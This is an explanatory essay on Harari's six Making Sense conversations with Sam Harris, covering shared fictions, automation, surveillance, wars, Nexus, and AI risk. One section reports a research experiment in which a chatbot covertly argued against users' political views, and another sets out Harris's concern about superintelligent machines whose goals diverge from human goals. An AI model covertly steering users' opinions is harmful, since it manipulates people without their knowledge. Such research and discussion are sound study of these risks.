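# Yuval Noah Harari's conversations with Sam Harris on Making Sense, 2017–2024

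## The six conversations and the first of them, in 2017

Between March 2017 and October 2024, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari appeared six times on the American author Sam Harris's podcast, originally called Waking Up and later renamed Making Sense. The two men talked about stories, meditation, work, a pandemic, two wars and artificial intelligence. Harari's views on artificial intelligence changed noticeably over the course of these conversations.

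Harari took his doctorate at Oxford and teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He specialised in medieval and military history before he wrote *Sapiens*, the one-volume history of the human species that made him famous. *Homo Deus*, which followed, is about what people may do with biotechnology and computing once hunger, disease and war no longer occupy most of their attention. Harris trained as a neuroscientist and writes about religion, ethics and the mind. Both men meditate, and meditation comes first in the list of topics for their first conversation.

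### The six episodes

Anyone can hear the opening part of an episode, the free portion; Harris keeps the rest of most episodes for subscribers. The notes he publishes with each one list topics from the whole conversation, including the part behind the paywall:

- Episode 68, Harris (2017), *Reality and the Imagination*, 19 March 2017: the need for stories, the power of technology, inequality, and meaning in a world without work.
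- Episode 138, Harris (2018), *The Edge of Humanity*, 19 September 2018: Harari's book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, with threats to liberal democracy, automation and AI.
- Episode 201, Harris (2020), *A Conversation with Yuval Noah Harari*, 1 May 2020: Covid-19, distrust of institutions and the future of surveillance.
- Episode 276, Harris (2022), *Defending the Global Order*, 22 March 2022: Russia's invasion of Ukraine and what it meant for relations between states.
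- Episode 341, Harris (2023), *Gaza & Global Order*, 16 November 2023: the Hamas attack of 7 October, the war in Gaza and Israeli politics.
- Episode 386, Harris (2024), *Information & Social Order*, 7 October 2024: Harari's book *Nexus*, democracy and dictatorship as information networks, and the Middle East.

Of the six lists of topics, only the one from 2018 mentions AI by name, though all six end with "and other topics".

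The podcast directory Metacast lists *The Edge of Humanity* at 2 hours 56 minutes and *Reality and the Imagination*, the 2017 conversation, at 1 hour 20 minutes. A 72-minute version of the 2017 conversation came out on 9 October 2023 in a feed called The Best of Making Sense, with a warning that Harris may have edited re-released episodes for relevance. A saved copy of Harris's original notes lists "the future of globalism" among the topics, but the current notes do not. The missing eight minutes may have covered that topic, though nobody has said so.

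The transcripts in circulation are machine-generated, so their exact wording is unreliable, and most of them stop where the free portion of the episode ends. For the rest, the public record consists of the topic lists, Harari's writing from the time, and his interviews with other people. His books show what he thought, but not what he told Harris.

### What Harris already thought about AI

Nine months before the first conversation, Harris gave a talk at the TEDSummit conference. Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, argued that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and may well not survive the experience. He asked his audience to find fault with any of three assumptions:

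1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will go on improving their machines.
3. Human beings stand nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

He saw no barrier in principle to a machine that thinks as flexibly as a person, because brains are made of atoms and brains think. He also expected people to keep working towards one unless a catastrophe ended civilisation, because they have Alzheimer's disease to cure and economies to understand.

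Harris worried about a machine so much more competent than its makers that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us", rather than about robot armies. People don't hate ants, he said, and will even step over them on the pavement, but they destroy them without a qualm when they want to put up a building. His argument didn't depend on whether the machine was conscious.

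Harris also held that the rate of progress didn't matter, because any progress at all would eventually lead to superintelligent AI. But if the gains shrink every year, progress can continue forever and still level off below that point. His argument needs progress that doesn't level off too early, and the second assumption doesn't quite guarantee that. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the think tank the Future of Life Institute, presented the three assumptions as enough to make superintelligent AI inevitable. They only make it likely, though that is enough to support Harris's concern.

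Harris's most striking figures were about speed. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is about right, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years, but the estimate holds only if thinking is the only slow part of research. A six-month drug trial would take just as long however fast the researchers could think. Harris estimated in the same way that a six-month lead in the race would be worth 500,000 years, and he feared that even a rumour of a breakthrough could drive a rival power to desperate action.

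Harris was uneasy even about an AI that did exactly what its makers wanted. He thought it would end most physical and intellectual work, and under present arrangements he expected a few trillionaires and mass unemployment. He admitted that he had no solution. He wanted more people to think about the problem, and something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI "aligned with our interests".

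Harris's view has hardly changed since. In the 2016 talk he called it "a total non sequitur" to take comfort from the danger being fifty or a hundred years off. In September 2025 he had Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the podcast, in Harris (2025), *Can We Survive AI?*, to discuss their case that superintelligent AI would end humanity. In April 2026, talking to the technology ethicist Tristan Harris in Harris (2026), *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, he used the same phrase to criticize the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who, as Sam Harris understood it, began to worry only when the time left suddenly looked short. In that episode Sam Harris also counted himself, "to some degree", among the very worried, and described the fear as one of building something with more power than people have, power that "we can't take … back".

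### Shared fictions

In the free portion of the first conversation, Harari explained how human beings became powerful by comparing them with chimpanzees, an argument he makes in full in *Sapiens*. One person alone is no match for a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees cooperate too, but only with individuals they know, and among humans personal acquaintance can hold together a group of only about 150. Harari argues that much larger groups, such as cities, armies and churches, are held together by shared fictions. By this he means things that exist because many people believe in them or agree on them, such as money, nations, gods and human rights. As the book puts it, nobody could persuade a monkey to give up its banana by promising it endless bananas in monkey heaven, though people often accept promises of that kind.

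Money was his other example. Nobody can eat or drink a banknote, and a shopkeeper accepts one from a stranger only because he expects others to accept it from him. *Sapiens* calls money the most successful system of trust people have devised, because it works even between enemies. Osama bin Laden, for example, hated American politics and culture but was happy to use dollars.

Harris objected to the word "fiction". Money and human rights, he told Harari, are not false in the way that paradise is false.

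He had a point. Someone who expects a twenty-dollar bill to buy lunch is right, because people agree that the bill is worth something. But someone who expects death in battle to lead to paradise is wrong if there is no paradise, however many people share the belief. The philosopher John Searle had worked out much of this in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), where he argued that a fact can depend entirely on human agreement and still be a plain fact that a person can be mistaken about. How much is in a bank account is a fact of this kind.

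Harari still kept the word, and *Sapiens* shows why he found it useful. The book separates three kinds of thing. Radioactivity is objective because it exists whether or not anyone believes in it. A child's imaginary friend is subjective and vanishes when the child stops believing. Money, law and gods are "inter-subjective" because they survive one person's doubts but would disappear if most people stopped believing in them. Harari says explicitly that these are not lies. A single word for all of them is convenient for a historian who wants to know how a million strangers came to build a cathedral or fight a war, since it matters very little for that purpose whether what they believed in was true.

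Using a single word for both beliefs hides the different ways they fail. A person can learn that money rests only on agreement and still spend it. Money is at risk when people suspect that *others* will stop accepting it, as in a bank run, whereas belief in paradise is at risk when the believer starts to wonder whether it's true. So it makes a practical difference which sort of fiction a society relies on, and Harris's distinction captures that difference in a way Harari's vocabulary can't.

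They returned to the subject in 2018, when Harris pressed Harari on human rights. Rights are the harder case because a right is not a prediction, like paradise, and calling it a convention, like money, seems to leave out what people care about in it. In *Sapiens*, Harari compares the American Declaration of Independence with the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law that ranked people as superiors, commoners and slaves. He says that both claimed universal and eternal principles and both were wrong, because equality and rights have no basis in biology. Harris, by contrast, had argued in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that moral questions have right and wrong answers because they are about the well-being of conscious creatures, which is a matter of fact.

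Harari and Harris disagree less than it seems, since Harari also thinks that suffering is real. *Homo Deus* even uses suffering as a test for telling real things from fictional ones. By that test a nation is fictional, because it doesn't suffer when it is defeated, though its wounded soldiers do. (The test can't be quite right, because it would make mountains fictional.) If suffering is real, then some arrangements cause less of it than others, and human rights may be one of them. People invented bridges too, but nobody calls a bridge a fiction or thinks that any design will do. Harari's claim that people made up human rights is therefore compatible with Harris's claim that there was something to get right in making them. But calling rights a "fiction" may lead readers to think that one story is as good as another, which Harari doesn't believe.

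### Stories with machines behind them

Harari's main claim about technology in 2017 was that it gives human stories the power to become real. For most of history, a story about eternal life could change only how people behaved. *Homo Deus* argues that biotechnology and computer algorithms could now let people reshape bodies and brains to fit their beliefs, and build virtual worlds complete with heavens and hells. This gives the argument about fictions some urgency, because a false story about what human beings are does more damage when its believers can redesign human bodies and brains.

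He expected some of these stories to come from Silicon Valley, which might found what he called "techno-religions". In *Homo Deus* these promise the old rewards of happiness and even eternal life, but through technology and before death. One of them, which he calls Dataism, values everything by what it adds to data processing. Harari defines "religion" broadly enough to include communism, which makes the prediction hard to get wrong. Taken literally, the prediction has done less well. The engineer Anthony Levandowski registered Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI, in 2015, dissolved it at the end of 2020 and announced its revival in 2023, but it never became a movement of any size. Still, others were using religious language about AI too, and Harris himself had ended his talk in 2016 by telling the audience that they were building "some sort of god".

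Fake news was widely discussed in March 2017, a few months after Donald Trump's election, but Harari said it was nothing new. That follows from his view of history, in which large groups have always lived by stories that were not true. He was right that falsehood is old, but his remark didn't address its speed or reach, which had changed. A year later, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published a study in *Science* of some 126,000 stories on Twitter. They found that people were 70 per cent more likely to pass on the false ones than the true ones. They could not compare Twitter with earlier ways of spreading news, so their study doesn't refute Harari's point, but it does make it less reassuring.

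Harari's remark about AI itself has aged worst. He said that electricity did not tell people what to do with it, and that the same holds for AI. He repeated the comparison in 2018, using trains instead of electricity. *Homo Deus* gives a longer version, in which people used trains, electricity and radio to build communist dictatorships, fascist regimes and liberal democracies, and South and North Korea made very different societies with access to the same technology. It's a good argument against the view that an invention determines a country's politics.

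The argument that technology leaves people free to choose is weaker, and Harari's own history of farming counts against it. In *Sapiens*, people take up wheat gradually and the population grows. Life becomes harder, which no one chose, and by then nobody can go back.

Harris's talk raises a different problem for the comparison, because a power station has no goals. Harris feared machines that have goals and pursue them more competently than people can. If such machines are possible, people's decisions about how to use them are only part of the danger. Harari later came to a similar view, and by the time of his interview with Fridman, in *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, he was describing "an alien intelligence" that understands people while they fail to understand it.

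In 2017 Harris's more immediate question was about jobs. He compared workers with horses, which engines replaced and which never found new work. This was also the good outcome in his talk, where the machines work as intended but most people can no longer sell their labor. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares in the companies that make the machines, so what happens to them depends a good deal on politics and on who gets the wealth. Harris asked about that too, and about what people would live for without work. The free portion stops as Harari begins to answer.

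The topics listed for the rest of the conversation include religion as a virtual reality game. Harari made that comparison on the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z, where he described religion as a game that gives people meaning "by imposing imaginary rules on an objective reality". On that view, people without jobs could still find meaning in invented rules, as people have for thousands of years, but this doesn't settle who would pay for their food.

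## The 2018 conversation on automation, manipulation and global rules

Harris recorded his second conversation with Harari before a live audience and released it in September 2018, soon after *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* came out. Harari argued that computers could learn to manipulate voters, that they could leave huge numbers of people with no economic value, and that no country could deal with these problems alone. He still compared AI to trains, because people decide how to use both, so he worried mostly about the companies and governments that would make those decisions.

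### Hacking humans

Elections and markets both leave the final decision to individuals, on the assumption that the voter knows best and the customer is always right. In *21 Lessons* Harari adds that elections measure what people feel rather than what they know. After the Brexit referendum, the biologist Richard Dawkins complained that nobody should have asked the public, himself included, to settle a question that required training in economics and politics. Harari answers that if voting were about expertise, there would be no good reason to give everyone an equal vote. Democracy makes more sense if people's feelings are the best guide to what they want and nobody else has access to those feelings.

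Harari thinks somebody will soon be able to read other people's feelings. He regards feelings as biological processes, which an outsider could read with enough data about a person, computing power and knowledge of the brain. He calls this hacking humans. The same year, he gave the journalist Nicholas Thompson an example from his life in *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*. He realised at 21 that he was gay, and he believes an algorithm that tracked his eyes as he watched television could have told him at 14. He said that if Coca-Cola had found out first, it could have shown him advertisements with shirtless men, and he would have bought Coke and thought it was his free choice.

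On stage with Harris, Harari said that authority can shift to a system once it understands people better than they understand themselves, even if it understands them imperfectly, and that most people don't understand themselves very well. Drivers already let navigation apps choose their route because the apps usually choose better. People might come to ask a machine whom to marry or vote for in the same way, or the machine's owner might steer them without their asking.

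The threshold is less exact than it sounds. Harari also told Thompson that a system need only be "better than the average human being", which is a different test. A computer that reads strangers' faces better than most people do would pass it without knowing anybody better than they know themselves. In *Homo Deus* he had relied on a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, who found that a computer given 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality better than their husband or wife did. But the researchers mostly scored the computer by its agreement with the person's own answers to a questionnaire, and nobody can lose to a computer on a test where their own answers are the key. (The computer did predict a few other things, such as drug use, better than the questionnaire did.)

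Harris replied that every conversation is an attempt to influence a mind. This objection is harder for Harari to answer than it looks, because both men reject free will. Harari can't say that a hacked choice has outside causes and an ordinary one doesn't. The obvious alternative is to distinguish them by whether people can see the influence and weigh it. Someone listening to an argument can look for flaws in it, but the man buying Coke doesn't know he is being influenced.

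Two large experiments with chatbots bear on that difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

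The researchers also tested whether personalisation made the model more persuasive. In some conversations the model had the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In others the researchers had trained it on data that also included facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Telling the model simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to pack in facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. So the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

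*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports in its literature review that other researchers have had different results with personal data. In one study, GPT-4 persuaded people better than human opponents did when it had personal details about them. The review suggests that results may differ because some researchers personalise using people's opinions and others use their demographic details.

Harari's man with the Coke doesn't know that anyone is trying to influence him. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject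 could come up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the same kind of case moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one question as a vote, the covert version shifted about 1 per cent of votes, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted 21 per cent.

The covert version failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had picked a topic with plenty of openings, paid people to have ten conversations a week, and later added prompts about economics to the site, but 40 per cent of the people assigned to the covert version still never saw the chatbot mention basic income. A passing remark also isn't very persuasive, even from a familiar assistant. If all of the effect came from the other 60 per cent, it was still under 0.06 standard deviations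 for them.

These results favour Harris. Open argument worked, and knowing the person added little to it. But open argument can still do harm when it is inaccurate, and neither experiment covers everything Harari had in mind. Neither team had years of data on its participants, or tracked their eyes or heart rates. They also tested opinions on policy, which may be harder to shift than a choice between two soft drinks. Harari hasn't supplied evidence for his claim that corporations could use such data to decide elections.

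### Irrelevance

Harris had compared workers with horses in 2017. In 2018, Harari worried about automation's effect on workers' power more than on their wages. He argued that irrelevance would be worse than exploitation, because people who exploit workers at least need them. Miners and factory hands could hurt the owners by striking, but people whose work nobody wants don't have that leverage.

He made the same argument about armies. For much of the twentieth century, governments needed millions of healthy, literate people to work in factories and serve in armies, so even rulers who cared little about the poor had a reason to build schools and hospitals. If a small professional force with drones and computers can win a war, rulers no longer have that reason.

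In *21 Lessons* Harari accepts that automation also creates jobs. He reports that the American armed forces needed about 30 people to fly each large drone over Syria, and at least 80 more to analyse what it collected. But he doubts that people who lose their jobs could fill the new ones. A farm worker who lost his job in 1920 could find work in a tractor factory, but a supermarket cashier who loses hers in 2050 probably can't become a drone pilot or a cancer researcher. Even if she does retrain, a machine may take her new job ten years later.

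The argument about armies has held up poorly so far. Russia and Ukraine have used drones heavily in their war and have still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. The wider argument has better support in countries that live on oil, where rulers depend much less on what citizens produce. Several Gulf monarchies provide their citizens with free health care and public jobs but allow them almost no say in government. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, although others dispute that oil is the cause. If the comparison is fair, people who become irrelevant may lose their political power well before they lose their income.

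Harris pointed out that some people have always lived without work, and that aristocrats seem to have been happy enough doing so. Harari gives a similar example in his book, writing that about half of Israel's ultra-Orthodox men never take a job, study scripture instead, and report high satisfaction with their lives. Both examples suggest that people can find meaning without employment. They are much weaker evidence about irrelevance as Harari defines it, because both groups had power. Aristocrats owned the land and commanded the army, and Israeli governments often need ultra-Orthodox parties for a majority.

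The usual proposal for supporting people without work is a universal basic income, and Harari had two objections to it. One was about who counts as "universal". Supporters nearly always mean everyone in one country, but automation in one country can destroy jobs in another. If machines in the United States start making the shirts that Bangladeshi workers now sew, the United States will gain the profits and tax revenue while those workers lose their jobs. He doubts that American voters would agree to send the money to Bangladesh.

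He also asked what "basic" means. Food and shelter are easy to include, but education and health care get more expensive as more becomes possible, and somebody has to decide how much of them is basic. He also argued that people's satisfaction depends on their expectations, which rise with their circumstances, so a payment that seems generous at first may later seem insultingly small.

There is some evidence for the point about expectations. The non-profit OpenResearch ran a trial in which 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. The researchers reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced stress at first, but that the improvement had faded by the second year. But a poor household has uses for $1,000 that don't depend on its expectations or on whether the money makes it calmer. The objection is stronger as a warning that governments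 would have to keep raising the payment than as a reason not to pay it.

Automation had not made masses of workers irrelevant by early 2026, though young workers were in some trouble. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to study Americans aged 22 to 25. It found that their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find that young people were entering exposed occupations at a rate about 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant.

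Both results are consistent with firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. That would be an odd start to the process Harari described, since he worried about a cashier too old to retrain, and the people losing out so far have the most time to do it. But he was writing about 2050, and a problem that starts with people never getting hired would be slow to appear in unemployment figures. The evidence settles little about his prediction, though it does count against the view that the whole process would have happened by now.

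### Rules that cross borders

Harari's question about Bangladesh concerns relations between states, and he thought the same was true of AI in general. He argued that no country can regulate AI alone, because a country that gives up a dangerous use of it will fear falling behind one that doesn't. Mutual suspicion is enough to make two governments build autonomous weapons that neither wants.

This argument works much better for weapons than for hacking humans. A government that wants to stop companies from manipulating its voters can restrict what data they collect and sell at home, whatever other countries allow. The European Union did something similar with its data protection law, which took effect four months before the episode. A country with such a law may lose some business, but the law doesn't leave it open to invasion.

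Harari also thought an agreement on AI would be harder to check than one on nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium and large specialised plants, and other countries can detect its tests from far away. People can write weapons software in an ordinary office, and much of the same software has peaceful uses. A government could sign a treaty and carry on in secret, and it would have good reason to think its rival was doing the same.

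The history of biological weapons supports him. The 1972 convention that banned them had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme. But the most capable AI models are easier to monitor than he suggests, because training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that such chips keep records that inspectors could use to check what their owners had trained. That might detect a large training run, though it would do little about a finished model that someone copies onto other machines.

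Harari doubted that inspection would be enough, so he put his hope in trust. He gave the example of France and Germany, which fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 but would now probably believe each other's promises not to build such weapons in secret. He concluded that even old enemies can learn to trust each other. He was right, but France and Germany began with joint supervision. In 1951 they joined four other countries in putting their coal and steel, which they had needed to fight the last war, under a common authority, so each could see what the other was doing. If countries followed this example with AI, they would jointly supervise chips and data centres before they learned to trust each other.

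Harris suggested that all this implied a world government. In *21 Lessons* Harari calls that idea doubtful and unrealistic, and asks instead for national politicians to give much more weight to global problems. He also doesn't want nations to disappear. Harris lists "the virtues of nationalism" among the episode's topics, and in the book Harari says national feeling gets millions of strangers to pay taxes for each other's schools and hospitals. Countries have made binding rules without a world government before, as in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry could find substitutes for those chemicals, and no country expected the chemicals to help it win a war.

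The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an agreement on AI, are now at least talking. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two sides would exchange their methods for testing advanced models before release. They would also tell each other about serious incidents, but neither had promised to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on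 AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump admitted that it had "some bad elements" but told the assembled leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Their dispute over American restrictions on advanced chips remained unresolved, and Ng expected them to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

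## From pandemic and war to information networks, 2020–2024

In 2018 Harari hoped that states would learn to trust each other's promises about AI. His next three conversations with Harris came during a pandemic and two wars, which gave him little reason for that hope. In October 2024 they discussed *Nexus*, his book about why societies with so much information make such bad decisions. Klein (2026) remarked in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* that Harari "really has one major topic: cooperation", and *Nexus* is about how information affects cooperation.

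### Surveillance and trust in 2020

Harris's notes for the May 2020 episode list distrust of institutions, misinformation, respect for science and the future of surveillance. Harari had discussed most of this nine days earlier in an interview with the German broadcaster DW, *The biggest danger is not the virus itself* (2020). He distinguished "over-the-skin" surveillance, which covers where people go and what they watch, from "under-the-skin" surveillance of their temperature, heart rate or brain activity. Under-the-skin surveillance would let governments hack humans, as he had warned in 2018, and he said it could lead to a new kind of totalitarian regime.

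He accepted that governments might need more surveillance in an epidemic, but he wanted citizens to be able to monitor governments too. If a state could track every citizen's movements, it could also show citizens where it was spending their taxes. He also pointed out that phones could exchange warnings directly about an infected person nearby, without a central authority collecting everyone's movements. In an essay that March, *the world after coronavirus* (2020), he had described the choice as between "totalitarian surveillance and citizen empowerment".

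Germany's contact-tracing app, launched in June 2020, relied on phones exchanging signals directly, while China gave people coloured health codes that controlled where they could go. In June 2022, officials in Henan province turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits. Harari had feared this kind of abuse, but the officials did it without using biometric data such as heart rates.

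Harari was too hopeful about public trust in science. He told DW that in the crisis people trusted science "more than anything else". The Pew Research Center found that 87 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, but only 73 per cent did by the autumn of 2023. Americans still had much more confidence in scientists than in journalists or elected officials.

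### Two wars

Harris's notes for the March 2022 episode on Ukraine list existential risk and "the civilizational importance of trust". They don't mention AI, but it seems to have come up, since a machine-made summary of the episode lists AI and climate change among the problems states can't manage once they stop cooperating. According to the summary, Harari argued that Russia was attacking a rule that protected India and African countries as much as the West. In a later interview, GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, he called it the most fundamental rule of the global order, "that you cannot just invade" another country. Without it, governments would spend more on weapons and some would want nuclear ones.

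The rule was never quite that strong, as the United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003 showed. It had become rare for a country to keep the land it invaded, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. Harari was right about the cost. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise spending on defence and security to 5 per cent of national income by 2035.

Ukraine's history also gives reason to doubt his hopes about AI. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Any government that considers giving up a dangerous technology in return for a rival's promise will remember that Russia later invaded Ukraine.

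The third of these conversations came out in November 2023, five weeks after Hamas attacked Israel. In his notes, Harris lists topics including "victim and perpetrator narratives", "compromise vs justice" and "the danger of focusing on the past", and again doesn't mention AI. The conflict is a hard case for anyone who thinks better information brings people together, because Israelis and Palestinians can each tell a largely true story in which they are the victims. More facts about 1948 may only make each side surer of its own story.

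The notes also list the failure of the Israeli army. Two weeks after the episode, *The New York Times* reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack and dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. Israel made this mistake despite having the information and a free press.

### Democracies and dictatorships as networks

Harris released *Information & Social Order* a month before the 2024 American election. The most detailed public account of the conversation is another machine-made summary, Summify's *Yuval Noah Harari*, which paraphrases the two men. Harari asks why human beings, who have reached the Moon and deciphered DNA, are also damaging the climate and could destroy themselves in a nuclear war. He blames bad information rather than human nature, arguing that decent people who believe false things will make bad decisions.

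Harari describes a society as an information network, meaning people, institutions and machines linked by the information they exchange. A dictatorship is centralised, so information flows to one hub, which makes the decisions. A democracy is distributed. In the United States, for example, Washington is a centre, but people elsewhere, such as in Hollywood, also make important decisions, and much of the country's information never passes through the government.

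A distributed network isn't necessarily a democracy. Medieval Europe had hardly any central authority, and local governments in China do about 85 per cent of the country's public spending. Harari's other, more important requirement is that a democracy has self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections, courts and a free press, which let institutions find and repair their own errors. He told Harris that Russia has none that could expose or correct Vladimir Putin's mistakes. The American mechanisms are slower than one might hope. Official investigators had concluded by 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of the weapons that President Bush had gone to war over, and voters re-elected him anyway. But the investigators could publish their findings, and his opponents could use them against him.

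### The naive view of information

Harari rejects what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that more information leads by itself to more truth and better decisions. In *Nexus* he attributes this view to Ronald Reagan, who expected the free flow of information to bring down dictatorships, and to much of Silicon Valley. Bill Gates admits that he once held it, and wrote of Harari in a comment printed in the book that "he's right and I was wrong".

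According to Summify, the reason Harari gave Harris was that truth is expensive, because somebody has to do the research and check it. Truth is also often complicated and can be painful to hear. Fiction costs almost nothing to make, and its author can keep it simple and flattering, so it has the advantage if nobody filters what people publish.

His historical example is the printing press, which spread science but also, as The Week notes in its digest of reviews, fears about witchcraft. *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for finding and killing witches, first appeared in 1486. The worst trials came about a century later, so it is hard to blame the book alone. But Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao, who studied 553 cities in central Europe, found in 2024 that new editions of the manual helped spread the trials.

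This account explains why fiction would do well in any period, which fits Harari's remark in 2017 that fake news is nothing new. It is less clear that fiction is winning now. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 election. Wikipedia is also a difficulty for the account, because it is free and nearly anyone can edit it, yet it is mostly accurate. Harari could answer that Wikipedia has the filters he wants, because its volunteers demand sources and delete claims that lack them. In that case truth needs rules that people enforce, but it doesn't always need expensive institutions.

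### Truth and order

Harari thinks a society needs order as well as truth. By order he means enough shared belief for millions of people to work together, and he thinks fictions usually supply it. To build an atom bomb, for example, a country has to get the physics right, but it also has to persuade millions of people to pay for the project or work on it. It can do that with a religion or a political ideology, but not with Einstein's equation. *Nexus* concludes that people have often put order before truth, and that their networks have therefore produced "a lot of power but little wisdom".

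The book builds this into its definition of information. Harari writes that information has "no essential link to truth" and that its defining feature is connection (quoted in Wink, 2025). The Kirkus Reviews review of *Nexus* adds that, as a result, "errors, lies, fantasies, and fictions are information, too". James Ball, reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, thought this was the sort of idea that seems profound to teenagers who have been smoking weed. He objected that if information is whatever connects, then a string that ties two pieces of glassware together is information.

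The string isn't quite a fair example, because Harari's claim that all information connects doesn't imply that everything that connects is information. Leaving truth out of the definition also has a precedent. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon measured the information in a message by how much uncertainty it removes, whether or not the message is true. But engineers can calculate Shannon's measure, while Harari's definition gives no way to tell how much information a network carries, or which of its connections come from information and which from roads or armies. His argument doesn't need the definition, since it requires only that false beliefs can hold people together.

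Historians object more to his method. Immerwahr (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, complained that Harari "boils all of history down to bullet points", and The Week quotes the same review on his "taste for provocative simplifications". Harari's favourite contrast in *Nexus*, between the American Constitution and the Ten Commandments, illustrates what such simplification leaves out.

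The Ten Commandments and the US Constitution both accepted slavery. The tenth commandment forbids people to covet a neighbour's slaves, along with his house and his ox. The Constitution protected slave owners, but it opens with "We the People", is presented as the work of human beings and includes a procedure for changing it. Americans used that procedure to abolish slavery in 1865. Nobody can amend the Ten Commandments, because they are presented as the word of God. So Harari prefers fictions that people acknowledge as their own work.

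But the amendment procedure abolished slavery only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Sacred texts don't stay fixed in practice, either. According to SuperSummary's *Nexus*, Harari argues that when nobody can change a text, power passes to those who interpret it. Rabbis used that power to read "an eye for an eye" as a demand for money. American judges do much the same, and their reinterpretations account for most constitutional change since 1971, when Americans last proposed an amendment and soon ratified it. The Constitution's real advantage is that later generations can openly say when judges got it wrong.

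### Attacks on institutions

Harari expects universities, courts and newspapers to do the expensive work of finding the truth. He describes populists as believing that these institutions serve only the elites who run them. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* points out that part of the left also reduces everything to power. Harari told Harris that if people trust no institution, only terror can hold a large society together, which suits a dictator.

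Elections alone can't protect democracy. Harari gave the example of Venezuela, where Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in July 2024. The opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations showing that he had lost heavily, but Maduro controlled the courts, and they upheld the result. Poland is a more hopeful case. The Law and Justice party spent eight years weakening the courts and used state television for propaganda, but it still lost power after the October 2023 election. Attacks on institutions make dictatorship easier, but they don't always lead to it.

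Harari argues that conservatives used to respect institutions because they doubted that anybody could design a better society from scratch, and they preferred slow repair. He now calls the Republican Party revolutionary because, in his view, it wants to destroy institutions rather than reform them. This appears in Harris's notes as "the suicide of conservatism". The second Trump administration has made the charge easier to defend. In April 2025 it froze about $2.2 billion in research money for Harvard after the university refused its demands, which included outside checks on the political views of students and staff. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful.

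Many conservatives would reply that the institutions failed first and refused to reform, and they have some good evidence. In June 2020 more than 1,000 American health workers and academics signed a letter that supported mass protests against racism but not protests against lockdowns, though the virus could spread at either. In 2015 researchers repeated 100 published psychology experiments, and only 36 per cent gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 per cent of the originals.

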